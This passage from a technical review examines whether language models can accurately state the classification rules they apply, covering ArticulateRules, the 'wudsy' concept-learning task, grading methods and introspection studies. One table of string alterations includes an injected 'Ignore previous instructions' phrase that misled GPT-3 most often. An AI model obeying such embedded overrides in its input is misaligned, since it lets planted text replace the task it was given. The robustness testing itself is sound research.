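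Converting a stated rule into a program can add precision that the statement didn't have. Loo and colleagues point out that the "or" in "large or blue" might not mean exactly what it means in logic, but a programmer has to choose a meaning. Someone who has seen the model's labels may choose the meaning that fits them, which raises the consistency between the stated rule and the labels. It is safer to have two people convert a sample of statements without seeing the labels and then compare what their programs do.

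### Statements that are hard to grade

A vague statement can fit several rules. "It depends on where lizard appears" could describe "starts with lizard", "ends with lizard" or "doesn't start with lizard", and a generous grader may read the right one into it. Zheng and colleagues' rubric gives 1 point for stating that class and role both matter without explaining how they combine. One way to test for vagueness is to ask two people who haven't seen the examples to label new strings using only the statement. If their labels differ, the statement is too vague to score for consistency.

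Graders can easily accept a wrong rule that resembles the right one. One of Sherburn and colleagues' fine-tuned models wrote "Repeats the word 'bat' and contains the word 'bat'" when the rule was "contains the word 'bat' at least 3 times". The two rules differ only on strings with exactly two occurrences of "bat". In other cases the model named the right word but got the logic wrong. When the rule was "does not contain the word 'suffix'", it wrote that the input contains "suffix" and a word starting with "s". A grader that checks only for the key word would accept both answers.

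The opposite mistake is to mark a correct rule wrong because it is long or unusual. When the rule was "small and blue", GPT-4 stated "small blue (circle or rectangle or triangle)", which is equivalent because it lists every shape. A grader could confirm this by applying both rules to all 27 kinds of object.

Some statements fit the examples but don't predict any other cases. In the weapon game, "the ranger who is a prophet needs a large red weapon and the captain who is a chirurgeon needs a short purple one" can be true of every example without predicting which weapon a captain who is a prophet needs. The statement then fits 100% of the examples, but its consistency on new combinations is undefined. A tester who leaves those combinations out of the calculation rewards the model for not stating a general rule.

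### Checking the grader

To check GPT-4 as a grader, Sherburn and colleagues took 110 statements from a fine-tuned GPT-3 model and graded each by hand against the correct rule. They set aside 32 to supply examples for the grading prompt and tested GPT-4 on the other 78. With 16 examples in its prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the human grades about 95% of the time. They judged this good enough to detect a large improvement in a model's statements.

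With 78 pairs, though, about 95% agreement means roughly four disagreements, and the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. A single figure also combines two kinds of error. If most of the pairs were not equivalent, a grader that rejected everything would score well too. Let p be the true share of correct statements, a the share of wrong statements that the grader accepts, and r the share of correct statements that it rejects. The share it reports is, on average,

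p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a.

If the grader accepts 5% of wrong statements (a) and rejects 5% of correct ones (r), a model that never states the right rule appears to succeed 5% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time appears to succeed 86% of the time. Wrongly accepted statements therefore matter most when correct ones are rare, so the tester should then read every accepted statement.

Zheng and colleagues checked their judge on 99 statements, 33 at each score level, which two people also graded. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.795 between the two people, 0.84 between the judge and one of them, and 0.79 between the judge and the other, so the judge agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other. This is evidence that the judge applied the rubric much as people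 do, but not that the rubric itself is good, because all three graders used the same one.

Zheng and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B as the judge but also tested it, and a model may favour statements worded like its own. They note that Qwen3.5-27B's statements received some of the lowest scores. This makes a large bias unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one, since a stricter judge might have scored those statements even lower. Zheng and colleagues recommend repeating the grading with a judge from another model family or with several judges.

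## Accurate labels without a correct statement: the ArticulateRules experiments

Sherburn and colleagues used ArticulateRules, the dataset behind the lizard task, to run the first systematic test of whether language models can state the rules they use to label strings. They published the results in May 2024 but did most of the work by June 2023, so the newest model they tested was GPT-4. Their main finding was that GPT-3 could label strings almost perfectly by a simple rule but could almost never state that rule, even after training on correct explanations.

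### The rules and the altered strings

The dataset has 29 templates for rules. The simplest depend on whether the text contains one thing, such as a particular word, a digit or a French word. Others depend on where a word appears ("ends with the word W"), how often it occurs ("contains the word W at least k times") or how the words are ordered ("words are in reverse alphabetical order"). Two are negative ("does not contain the word W" and "does not start with the word W"). Many of the rest join two simpler conditions with "and" or "or". Filling in a template with different words gives a new rule, so a model has to find the relevant word in each prompt instead of memorising one, such as "lizard".

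The five items in an ordinary string come from the 1,000 most common English words (leaving out function words such as "the"), 100 common French words and the digits 0 to 9. To find out which of the 15 types of alteration were hardest, Sherburn and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten altered strings of each type for each rule.

| Alteration | Example | Strings GPT-3 mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the string with an instruction | "Ignore previous instructions" and a label to give | 92.9% |
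| Add formatting marks | `*dog* cat lizard` | 67.6% |
| Insert spaces inside a word | d og | 66.7% |
| Change the part of speech | Paris → Parisian | 66.2% |
| Change upper or lower case | dOG | 63.8% |
| Use a common misspelling | acquire → aquire | 60.9% |
| Substitute a synonym | dog → canine | 54.6% |
| Remove spaces between words | dogcat lizard | 53.8% |
| Translate a word | cat → gato | 51.2% |
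| Jumble letters | apparent → apaprent | 46.9% |
| Insert random letters | dog → dosg | 38.8% |
| Have GPT-3 fill a gap in the string | dog … lizard → dog Cat lizard | 38.3% |
| Use fewer words | dog cat | 37.5% |
| Use more words | dog cat lizard pig | 33.8% |
| Move a word | cat dog lizard | 31.9% |

Guessing would mislabel about half, so GPT-3 did clearly worse than guessing on the first six types. The prompts in this test contained only ordinary examples, so some of the errors, such as those on "dog" between asterisks, reflect reasonable readings of the prompt. The prompts in the main tests without fine-tuning also contained altered examples.

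### GPT-3 and GPT-4 without extra training

Sherburn and colleagues tested four base models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series and GPT-4, which is instruction-tuned. The base models run from Ada, with 350 million weights, through Babbage and Curie to the largest, with 175 billion, which they call simply GPT-3. Each model's scores are averages over its own three best templates, those on which it labelled ordinary strings most accurately:

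| Model | Labels, ordinary strings | Labels, altered strings | Rule chosen from two | Rule in free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 95.8% | 82.2% | 51.0% | 0% |
| Babbage | 91.7% | 72.6% | 51.0% | 0% |
| Curie | 93.8% | 76.1% | 43.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-3 | 99.0% | 89.8% | 44.8% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93.1% | 100% | 71.9% |

Every score except those for altered strings is based on 96 answers, with 32 problems for each template. GPT-3 labelled 95 of 96 ordinary strings correctly but stated the rule correctly only 7 times. When given two options, it chose the correct rule 43 times, no better than guessing, which would average 48. GPT-4 chose the correct option every time and wrote a correct rule 69 times.

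Those 69 correct statements were very unevenly spread across the three rule templates. The paper gives GPT-4's free-text score a standard error of 2.17 percentage points, and its margins match the average of three standard errors, one for each template. The only split of 69 that produces this figure is 32, 32 and 5. The two perfect scores have standard errors of zero and 5 out of 32 has one of about 6.5 points, so the average is 2.17. GPT-4 therefore stated two kinds of rule correctly every time and the third kind only 5 times out of 32. The same calculation for GPT-3 gives 7, 0 and 0.

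Sherburn and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 still fails to state around 30% of rules correctly, but nearly all of these failures came from one template. GPT-4 picked the correct option in all 32 multiple-choice questions for that template, so it could recognise rules of this kind even though it usually couldn't state them.

Three templates are too few to estimate how often GPT-4 would state other rules it labels well. The published margin of 2.17 points covers only the variation between problems on the same three templates. If we treat the three scores of 100%, 100% and 16% as a random sample from a larger set of rules, the standard error of their average is about 28 points.

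Comparing the models with each other is even harder, because each has its own three best templates. Ada labelled altered strings more accurately than the larger Babbage and Curie, but this may be chance, or Ada may have had easier rules. GPT-4 may also have had to state harder or easier rules than GPT-3. "Contains a digit", for instance, may be easier to state because it doesn't require the model to name a particular word. A fairer comparison would use the same rules for every model and leave out any rule that one of them labels badly.

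This problem doesn't affect the gap within a single model, because GPT-3's 99% for labels and 7% for statements come from the same three templates. The gap also doesn't seem to come from graders rejecting unusual but accurate descriptions. Sherburn and colleagues read 200 of the statements themselves, and each one either gave the true rule or contradicted the labelled examples in the prompt. They found no statement of a different rule that described the model's labels well.

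### Training GPT-3 to label by ten rules

GPT-3 may have failed only because it is a base model, with little training in answering questions. It also labelled few kinds of rule well enough for a fair test. With 32 ordinary examples in the prompt, it exceeded 90% accuracy on only five of the 29 templates.

Sherburn and colleagues first tried to improve the model's labels without fine-tuning. They reworded the prompt, varied the number of examples from 2 to 128, added up to five solved tasks and restricted the vocabulary to single-token words. They also had a related model, text-davinci-003, write out its reasoning before each label. None of this helped much. When the rule was "words are in reverse alphabetical order", text-davinci-003 copied out more than twenty words from the examples, stated a rule made up mostly of placeholder letters and then gave the wrong label.

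Fine-tuning worked much better. It went as follows:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 300 labelling problems with ordinary strings. The number of templates on which it exceeded 90% rose from 5 to 20.
2. They kept ten templates for the rest of the experiment.
3. They fine-tuned the model on another 500 problems, this time with altered strings. It then exceeded 90% on both ordinary and altered strings for all ten templates.
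4. They asked this label-trained model to choose the rule from two options or write it in free text.
5. They fine-tuned it on correct answers to one of these two kinds of question and asked again about rules it had not seen in that training.

According to the paper, the ten templates selected in the second step had perfect scores on ordinary strings. But its results list eleven perfect scores, and one of the ten selected, "contains the word W at least k times", had scored 93%. The discrepancy is small and hardly affects the conclusions.

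Because the label-trained model had seen every type of alteration in training, its high scores on altered strings don't show whether it used the ten rules or how it would label unfamiliar alterations. To test this, Sherburn and colleagues repeated the third step several times, each time leaving out one of the three types that had misled GPT-3 most often. On strings of the omitted type, the resulting model was at least 90% accurate for all ten templates when the strings contained an instruction, for six when they had extra spaces and for three when they had formatting marks. For "contains the word W", it labelled only 70% of the strings with formatting marks correctly.

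The label-trained model may therefore have used rules that differ from the true ones on some unusual strings. Its wrong statements could accurately reflect those rules only if they described the differences, and none of the hundreds that were read did.

### Ten rules labelled, none stated

The label-trained model made 200 attempts to state its rules in free text, 20 for each template, and none were correct. If every attempt had the same chance of success, zero successes would put that chance below about 1.5% at 95% confidence.

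Sherburn and colleagues then trained the model to explain. For each template, they fine-tuned a copy on 500 correct explanations of rules from the other nine and tested it on the one they had left out. The multiple-choice training was similar but left out two templates at a time, because with only one left out, the model could have learned to pick whichever option looked unfamiliar.

The table gives the label-trained model's accuracy on altered strings, its multiple-choice score before and after training on correct answers, and its free-text score after training on correct explanations.

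| Template | Labels, altered strings | Choice of two, before | Choice of two, after | Free text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains W and W′ in sorted order | 96.7% | 81.1% | 49.6% | 40% |
| Contains W and a digit | 96.7% | 68.2% | 76.0% | 15% |
| Contains W | 100% | 59.7% | 95.2% | 5% |
| Contains W at least k times | 96.7% | 77.3% | 97.0% | 0% |
| Contains W and W′ | 93.3% | 83.7% | 94.6% | 0% |
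| Does not contain W | 100% | 16.5% | 91.7% | 0% |
| Does not start with W | 100% | 8.3% | 72.9% | 0% |
| Ends with W | 92.3% | 44.2% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Repeats W and contains W′ | 96.7% | 64.5% | 85.8% | 0% |
| Starts with W | 100% | 32.4% | 74.1% | 0% |

After training on explanations, none of the model's statements were correct for seven of the ten templates. Each 0% is based on about 20 statements, so the true success rate for any one of these templates could be as high as 14%. Even for the simplest template, "contains the word W", only one statement in 20 (5%) was correct.

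Sherburn and colleagues tried to improve the results by varying the amount of training and the number of explanations, from 100 to 1,000. They also had GPT-4 reword the explanations so that the model wouldn't see the same phrases repeatedly. On "contains the word W", this raised the score from one correct statement in 20 to three, which could easily be chance. Adding solved examples with hand-written reasoning made no difference.

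Multiple-choice results were more mixed. Averaged over the ten templates, the label-trained model scored 54% before the extra training, close to guessing. But it scored far below 50% on some templates, and as low as 8%. The published margins imply about 130 questions per template, too many for chance to explain a score that low, so the model was responding to something in the question. It may have picked the option that looks most like the strings labelled True. When the rule is "does not contain lizard", those strings never contain "lizard", so the correct option names a word missing from all of them.

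The extra training raised the average multiple-choice score to 79% and the score for "does not contain W" from 17% to 92%. The model had seen no explanation of that kind of rule, so the training must have taught it something more general about comparing the options with the examples. But its free-text score on the same template stayed at zero. Which rules were easy also depended on the format. "In sorted order" had the best free-text score after training and the worst multiple-choice score.

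These results weaken the idea that GPT-3 failed only because it was a base model. After training on 500 explanations, it wrote statements in the expected form and often named the right word, but still gave the wrong rule. Sherburn and colleagues also argue that instruction tuning can't fully explain GPT-4's success, since their fine-tuned GPT-3 did so badly. This doesn't follow, because instruction tuning covers a wide range of requests, whereas these 500 explanations covered nine kinds of rule. They acknowledge the lack of variety and say they may not have tried hard enough to find a simple form of fine-tuning that works.

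### What the wrong statements looked like

The appendix gives examples of what the model wrote after its training on explanations.

| True rule | The model's statement | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| contains "broke" | "broke" is in position 4 and is not capitalised | adds a position |
| contains "oh" and "soft" | contains "soft" and "oh" in alphabetical order | adds an order |
| ends with "sharp" | contains "sharp" and a noun | loses the position and adds a noun |
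| starts with "oh" | contains "oh" and "less" in alphabetical order | loses the position and adds a word and an order |

Every statement in the table mentions "sharp". The model had evidently learned that the word mattered, but not that its position did.

Some of the errors look like misplaced pieces of the training explanations. "In alphabetical order" appears in two of the statements above. Neither rule involves order, but one of the other templates does. Sherburn and colleagues also found that the model combined whole rules. It stated, for example, that a string doesn't start with "gold" and doesn't contain "gold" anywhere else, which joins the two negative templates. Occasionally it invented something new, such as a rule that placed one word in position 4 and another in position 7, although the ordinary strings had only five words.

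### The linear-classifier hypothesis

Sherburn and colleagues offer one possible explanation for the label-trained model's failure, which they did not test. Before a language model picks its next token, its last layer produces a long list of numbers, h₁, h₂ and so on. Fine-tuning on labels may simply have added a *linear classifier* to these numbers. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold b:

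answer True if w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … > b, otherwise answer False.

Such an addition could make the labels accurate without affecting what the model writes when asked for the rule, in which case the model would have no way to report it.

The hypothesis requires the original model's last layer to indicate already whether the new string fits the pattern in the prompt, because the important word changes from prompt to prompt and fixed weights can't store a particular one, such as "lizard". The classifier would only turn that information into a label. GPT-3 would then have computed more about the rules before fine-tuning than its labels showed.

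But the hypothesis can't explain the whole gap. Without any fine-tuning, GPT-3 labelled 99% of ordinary strings correctly but stated only 7% of the rules, so an added classifier can't have caused the difference.

A direct test would compare models whose fine-tuning changed different layers. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) ran such a test on a different task in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to make choices for fictional characters, such as which of two hotels to book. Each character had hidden, randomly chosen weights for five attributes, such as room size and noise. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute.

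The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to make good choices before it could accurately report how it made them. Early in training, the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden weights, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included a report. Atkinson and colleagues removed the effect of fine-tuning from successive layers and found that the later version relied on changes five or six layers earlier in the network than the early version did.

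They then trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a smaller, 40-layer model that had failed to report accurately when they trained all its layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate. This fits the idea that a model can use what it learned near the end of the network without being able to describe it, but it doesn't support the specific claim about a classifier on the last layer. In the 64-layer models that reported badly, choices depended most on layer 49.

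Models fine-tuned on decisions can sometimes describe them. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used the same kind of task with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The review *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 between the weights these models reported and the weights behind their choices. Training on accurate reports raised the correlations further, whereas training on correct explanations barely helped GPT-3. However, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini only had to supply a number for each of five attributes named in the question, which is more help than a free-text question about a lizard rule provides.

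### No published results for recent models

Nobody appears to have published ArticulateRules results for any model released in 2025 or 2026. The dataset's public repository, *articulate-rules* by danesherbs, includes instructions for testing other models but no later scores. It has had very little activity since its release in March 2024.

The closest thing to a later run of the ArticulateRules experiments is *Testing LLMs' Ability to Learn and Articulate Classification Rules*, a small framework by eggsyntax from late 2024. It supports GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its example code prompts a model to state a rule only after the model has labelled at least 90% of test cases correctly. But it uses its own test files, written by a language model, and its documentation includes no results.

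Other researchers have moved to different tasks. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a LessWrong post, describes experiments that train models on tasks such as chess puzzles and table lookups, then ask for the task's rules in a separate conversation. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) have one model label texts according to an instruction and a second model infer the instruction from the labels. They score the inferred instruction by how well it reproduces the labels on new texts. Across about 1,200 concepts, those that models could already convey fully were mostly local patterns, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise.

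Most ArticulateRules templates are local patterns simpler than that, so current models may well state many of them correctly, though this is a guess until someone tests it. Cost is unlikely to prevent such a test, because Sherburn and colleagues kept the dataset small enough that the tests that don't involve fine-tuning can be repeated for tens or hundreds of dollars.

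## Statements that fit the model's labels but not the true rule

In the ArticulateRules experiments, GPT-3's wrong statements didn't describe its labels either. Loo and colleagues found that GPT-4's stated rules, by contrast, predicted nearly all of its labels, even though most of its final rules were wrong. Because GPT-4 wrote each rule just before the labels, the labels may have followed from the stated rule, although the match makes the statements look like accurate reports of a mistaken rule.

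### The "wudsy" task

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman designed the task in *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (2016) to find out which logical concepts people use when they learn a rule. They told 1,596 online participants that "wudsy" was a word in an alien language and asked them to discover its meaning. Each participant saw a group of one to five objects, marked the ones they thought were wudsy, saw the correct answers and moved on to the next group. Earlier groups stayed on the screen with their correct labels. A full run had 25 groups.

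Loo and colleagues count 112 rules for what "wudsy" could mean, though the original paper counts 108. In 34 of them, the label depends only on the object's own features, joined by "and", "or", "not" or *exclusive or*, which means exactly one of two conditions holds. For example, an object might be wudsy if it is blue or a circle, but not both. The other 78 rules also need *quantifiers*, expressions such as "all", "some" or "the only". If wudsy means "the only blue object", the label of a blue triangle depends on whether anything else in its group is blue.

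Loo and colleagues gave the task to language models by describing each object in words, such as "medium blue rectangle". They tested GPT-4 on the same lists of objects in two experiments. In the first it only labelled each new group, and in the second it also stated a rule before giving the labels. In both prompts, they told GPT-4 that the rule might depend on the other objects in a group.

### Consistent labels, wrong rules

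The table compares GPT-4 with people and with a Bayesian model, a program that learns rules by weighing candidate rules against each other. Label accuracy is for the last quarter of each list, about 18 objects per rule, when the examples gave the most information.

| | GPT-4 | Bayesian model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| **34 simpler rules** | | | |
| Label accuracy, labels only | 98.7% | 99.4% | 93.2% |
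| Label accuracy, rule stated first | 93.4% | – | – |
| Consistency of stated rules with labels | 96.3% | 90.2% | – |
| Fit of stated rules to the examples | 90.1% | 95.7% | – |
| Final rules equivalent to the true rule | 44.1% | 82.4% | – |
| **78 quantified rules** | | | |
| Label accuracy, labels only | 73.7% | 88.1% | 79.2% |
| Label accuracy, rule stated first | 68.7% | – | – |
| Consistency of stated rules with labels | 95.5% | 89.6% | – |
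| Fit of stated rules to the examples | 76.6% | 88.9% | – |
| Final rules equivalent to the true rule | 0% | 22.7% | – |

For the quantified rules, the consistency and fit figures come from a random sample of 16 rules.

GPT-4's stated rules were about as consistent with its labels on the quantified rules as on the simpler ones, but they were correct nearly half the time on the simpler rules and never on the quantified ones. On the simpler rules, GPT-4 labelled at least as accurately as people did, whether or not it was asked to state the rule. On the quantified rules, it labelled less accurately than people, and did even worse when it had to state a rule.

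The Bayesian model combines logical concepts from a built-in library into candidate rules. It gives more weight to shorter rules and to rules that explain the labels better. Loo and colleagues treated the candidate with the most weight as the model's stated rule. The Bayesian model had an advantage over GPT-4 because its library already contained the quantifiers and its settings had been fitted to human answers on the task.

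There is no human figure to compare with GPT-4's 44.1%. Piantadosi and colleagues asked participants after groups 5, 10 and 25 to describe what "wudsy" meant, but the descriptions were too ambiguous to analyse. For example, people wrote "tallest" both when the rule required a single tallest object and when it allowed ties.

### Three rules that GPT-4 stated

These are three of the rules GPT-4 gave for the last group in a list, with the share of the earlier examples each one fits.

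| True rule | GPT-4's rule | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| circle and not blue | green or yellow circle | 100% |
| if it is a circle, it is blue | rectangle or triangle | 93% |
| circle or blue, but not both | large green or medium yellow circle | 71% |

"Green or yellow circle" is equivalent to the true rule because blue, green and yellow are the only colours. The Bayesian model did slightly worse here. Its best rule, "green circle", misses yellow circles.

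The rule "if it is a circle, it is blue" is True of every object except green and yellow circles. GPT-4's rule, "rectangle or triangle", wrongly leaves out blue circles, which are three of the 27 possible kinds of object. It fit 93% of the examples, so about five of the 70 or so contradicted it, even though the prompt required a rule that fit every label so far. The Bayesian model made the same mistake.

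Another list used the rule "if it is not blue, it is not a circle". This is equivalent to the rule in the last paragraph, and GPT-4 never saw the experimenters' wording, so it faced the same problem with different objects. This time it stated a long but equivalent rule, "blue or (green and not circle) or yellow (rectangle or triangle)". Whether GPT-4 found a rule therefore depended partly on chance, either in the objects it saw or in the random choice of its words. Loo and colleagues ran it only once on each list, so the 44.1% (15 of 34 rules) could easily have been several rules higher or lower.

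GPT-4 failed badly on exclusive or. The rule "circle or blue, but not both" makes 12 of the 27 kinds of object True, six of them green or yellow circles and six of them blue rectangles or triangles. GPT-4's stated rule, "Large green or medium yellow circle", covers only two of the 12. If all kinds were equally common, it would correctly label 17 of the 27, or 63%, barely better than the 56% from labelling everything False. The true rule can be stated without the term "exclusive or", as "green or yellow circle, or blue rectangle or triangle", which uses only words GPT-4 used elsewhere.

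### How a list of features can stand in for a rule

None of GPT-4's final statements for the 78 quantified rules mentioned the other objects in the group. Loo and colleagues describe GPT-4 as listing features of objects that had earlier been labelled True. Some of these lists predict labels well even though they leave out the other objects, which the true rule depends on.

In one case, an object was True if it was blue or if nothing else in its group was larger. GPT-4's rule was "large or blue", which fitted 91% of the examples. A large object is always among the largest in its group, so both rules label it True. But in a group with no large objects, a medium green triangle is True under the true rule, because nothing is larger, and False under GPT-4's rule.

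How often this happens depends on the size of the group. Suppose every kind of object is equally likely and each object is drawn independently. Two-thirds of objects aren't blue, a third are medium and a third are small. In a group of n objects, the chance that nothing is larger than a given medium object is (2/3)ⁿ⁻¹, and for a small object it is (1/3)ⁿ⁻¹. The two rules therefore disagree on a share of objects equal to

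(2/3) × [(1/3)(2/3)ⁿ⁻¹ + (1/3)(1/3)ⁿ⁻¹].

The rules disagree on about 5% of objects in groups of five, so the list looks almost perfect there. They disagree on 44% of single objects, because a lone object is always the largest in its group. Averaged over the task's mix of group sizes, the rules agree on about 88% of objects, close to the 91% that GPT-4's rule achieved. A tester could therefore expose the list by showing GPT-4 objects one at a time.

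A stated rule can also fit well because few objects satisfy the true rule. When the rule was "the only blue circle", GPT-4 stated "small blue circle", which fitted 98% of the examples. But only one object in nine is a blue circle, so labelling everything False would be right about 90% of the time.

For other quantified rules, no list of features can work. One rule made an object True if it had the same colour as all other objects of its shape in the group. When objects are drawn at random, every combination of colour, shape and size is equally likely to be True under this rule, so on new objects a list of features can do no better on average than giving every object the same label. GPT-4 stated the rule as "blue or triangle or green circle or yellow rectangle", which fitted 58% of the examples.

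GPT-4 sometimes stated a rule about the whole group before the end of a list, but these made up only 4.4% of its statements in the sample of 16 quantified rules, and none of these was right. When the rule was "exactly one blue object in the set", it once stated "unique size in group". Loo and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 might have used quantifiers more often if the prompt had listed them, but they didn't test this.

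They also suggest that people may build up lists in the same way. High accuracy can't show whether people do this, because a participant can do well with a closely related rule. Piantadosi and colleagues give the example of someone who learns "one of the largest" when the rule is "the unique largest".

Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-7b on human answers, and it then closely matched people's labels for new lists of objects. Its probability of answering True accounted for 84.8% of the variation in how many people called an object wudsy, more than the Bayesian model did. Gemma matched people about as well on 20 rules left out of the fine-tuning, but less well on rules about majorities and minorities, which were unlike any in the fine-tuning.

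This experiment compared only labels and used a different model from the one that stated rules, so it gives no direct evidence about whether GPT-4's lists resemble the rules people have in mind. In the Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026), Jake Russin, a researcher who works with Pavlick but took no part in the study, also cautions that human-like behaviour may come from imitation instead of shared principles, because language models learn to predict human language.

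### Whether the labels and the stated rules share a source

Loo and colleagues conclude from GPT-4's high consistency that it probably has a single internal representation of the rule, which it uses both to label objects and to describe what it was doing. They call this the most parsimonious interpretation of the result.

Chance can't explain the consistency. On the quantified rules, GPT-4's labels were right 68.7% of the time and its stated rules fitted 76.6% of the examples. If errors in the two were unrelated, they would agree only when both were right or both were wrong:

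0.687 × 0.766 + 0.313 × 0.234 ≈ 0.60.

The observed figure was 95.5%. The calculation is rough because the two accuracies cover different objects, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. GPT-4's labels and stated rules usually erred on the same objects.

But GPT-4 could have achieved this without a common representation, by applying the rule it had just written. The test was also narrow. GPT-4 stated a new rule for every group, and Loo and colleagues compared each rule only with the labels in the same reply, which averaged about three.

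Consistency isn't a good measure of whether a model's labels and stated rule come from the same source. The Bayesian model draws both from the same set of weighted candidate rules, yet it was less consistent than GPT-4. Loo and colleagues attribute this to a noise setting that makes the model sometimes label without using the rule. The model also labels by a weighted vote of all the candidates, which may contribute because the vote can differ from the label given by the highest-weighted rule.

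The published figures also show that GPT-4's stated rules don't describe the labels it gave when nobody asked for a rule. In the labels-only experiment, its average error on the 34 simpler rules was 1.3%, so its error rates on the individual rules add up to about 34 × 1.3% = 44%. Three of those rules used exclusive or. Even if all its errors were on these three, its average accuracy on them would still be about 85%. But the final rules it stated for them fitted an average of 66% of the examples (74%, 71% and 53%).

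This comparison is inexact because the accuracy covers only the last quarter of each list, while the fit covers all the earlier examples. Still, GPT-4 almost certainly labelled these objects by something better than the rules it later stated. When it had to state a rule first, however, its error rates added up to about 224%, so its labels could easily have followed the faulty rules.

Stating the rule may therefore have made the labels worse, but the prompts' layouts also differed, which could have caused some of the drop in accuracy. In the labels-only prompt, the correct labels for earlier groups appeared as GPT-4's own replies, while in the other prompt they were in the user's message. Whatever caused the drop, the stated rules describe GPT-4's labels-only behaviour poorly, because they fit the labels it gave there badly.

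A later run suggests that stating a rule first doesn't always reduce accuracy. In March 2025, Loo and colleagues repeated the labelling experiment with the same version of GPT-4 but could not reproduce its earlier performance. They attribute this to unannounced changes to the model, but the new prompt also asked for a best guess at the rule before the labels, which the original labels-only prompt had not. GPT-4's accuracy was again 98.7% on the simpler rules but 69.3% on the quantified ones, close to the earlier 68.7% with a stated rule. The request for a rule may therefore explain part of the difference. Loo and colleagues report only label results for this run, so we can't tell whether the stated rules had also improved.

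### Separating the statement from the labels

A better test would ask GPT-4 for the labels and the rule in separate conversations, with the same examples in both. If the stated rule still predicted about 96% of the labels, including wrong ones, the match could not be the result of GPT-4 reading its own statement. If the match fell to about the level expected when errors in the labels and the rule are unrelated, the original figure would mostly reflect GPT-4's ability to follow the rule it had written.

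The test should include many objects on which the stated rule and the true rule disagree. For the rule about the largest object, these would be small and medium objects that aren't blue, each shown alone. The tester could also replace GPT-4's stated rule with a different one before GPT-4 labels a group. If the labels matched the substitute even where the examples contradicted it, the written rule determined the labels.

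*Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a student thesis from Brown University, reports a related test on a small Llama 3.1 model. The experimenters raised the same objection about the order of rule and label, so they had the model give its label first. The model could still fit its stated rule to that label, so this isn't equivalent to using separate conversations.

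The thesis describes three experiments:

- The experimenters copied internal activity from one run of the model into another, which sometimes reversed the label. In the two rules they report, the stated rule never changed along with the label.
- They kept the examples the same but changed the new object to one that should get the same label. Over five rules with ten sets of examples each, the stated rule changed meaningfully about 80% of the time.
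- They swapped the model's label from True to False, or the reverse, before it stated a rule. The stated rule changed about 90% of the time.

If one stable representation of the rule produced both the label and the stated rule, changing it should often have changed both, and a new object with the same correct label shouldn't have affected the stated rule. The results are therefore evidence against a common representation in this model. However, some of the changes in the second experiment may have been random, since a model can state different rules when given the same prompt twice. The first and third results are also hard to reconcile, because if swapping the written label usually changes the stated rule, reversing the label through internal changes should have changed it too, at least sometimes.

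The result may not apply to GPT-4, because the small model was poor at labelling objects and stating a rule in the same reply. Two much larger Llama models did better than GPT-4 when the experimenters repeated the rule-first task, so they would be better candidates for a test in separate conversations.

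## Correct statements that the model does not apply

In the "wudsy" task, GPT-4's stated rules were often wrong but still matched the labels it gave in the same reply. A model can also state the true rule but give labels that don't fit it. It may follow the stated rule but make mistakes in applying it, or it may consistently use a different rule. Users need to know which, because mistakes in applying the stated rule can occur on any input and are often worth fixing with a second check, whereas a model that uses a different rule will make the same mistake on every input of a certain kind.

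### Telling a slip from another rule

Suppose a model states the true rule, "contains lizard", and labels 100 new strings. Of these, 25 start with "lizard", 25 contain it later on and 50 don't contain it. The model gets 25 labels wrong, so its accuracy is 75%. Its consistency with the stated rule is also 75%, because that rule is the true one. Any 25 errors would give the same two figures, so the tester has to check which strings the model mislabelled to look for the cause.

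| Strings | Number | Errors if the model labels by "starts with lizard" | Average errors if slips are equally likely on every string |
|---|---|---|---|
| start with "lizard" | 25 | 0 | 6.25 |
| contain "lizard" later on | 25 | 25 | 6.25 |
| don't contain "lizard" | 50 | 0 | 12.5 |

If the 25 errors fell at random among the 100 strings, 11 or more would fall on the strings with a later "lizard" only about 1.4% of the time. Suppose the tester finds 24 of the 25 errors there. Chance can't explain this, and "starts with lizard" predicts 98 of the model's 100 labels, compared with 75 for the rule it stated. The model is therefore using "starts with lizard", and its statement is true but doesn't describe its labels.

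If the errors are spread across all three kinds of string, no simple alternative rule predicts the model's labels better than the stated rule does. In that case, the model is using the rule it states but makes mistakes in applying it.

Errors can also cluster when no other rule is involved. A model may follow "contains lizard" but miss the word more often the later it comes in the string. It should then make few errors when "lizard" is the second word and more when it is the fifth. A model that uses "starts with lizard" should get nearly all strings of both kinds wrong. Shorter strings also help distinguish the two models, because the first will probably label "stone lizard" True and the second will still label it False.

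The tester can also present the same string several times at a temperature above zero. A random error should disappear on some attempts. An error that recurs every time may mean that the model is applying another rule or that the string is too hard for it, so repetition works best when combined with easier versions of the string.

### When a program applies the model's own rule

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, gave an early and clear demonstration that a model can write a good rule and then fail to carry it out. They compared GPT-4 with a program that applied the same rule to the same inputs. The procedure was as follows:

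1. GPT-4 saw a few examples and proposed five rules.
2. A program applied each rule to those examples and picked the rule that got the most right.
3. If the best rule still made mistakes, GPT-4 saw the mistakes and proposed five new rules. There were at most three rounds.
4. A program applied the final rule to new inputs.
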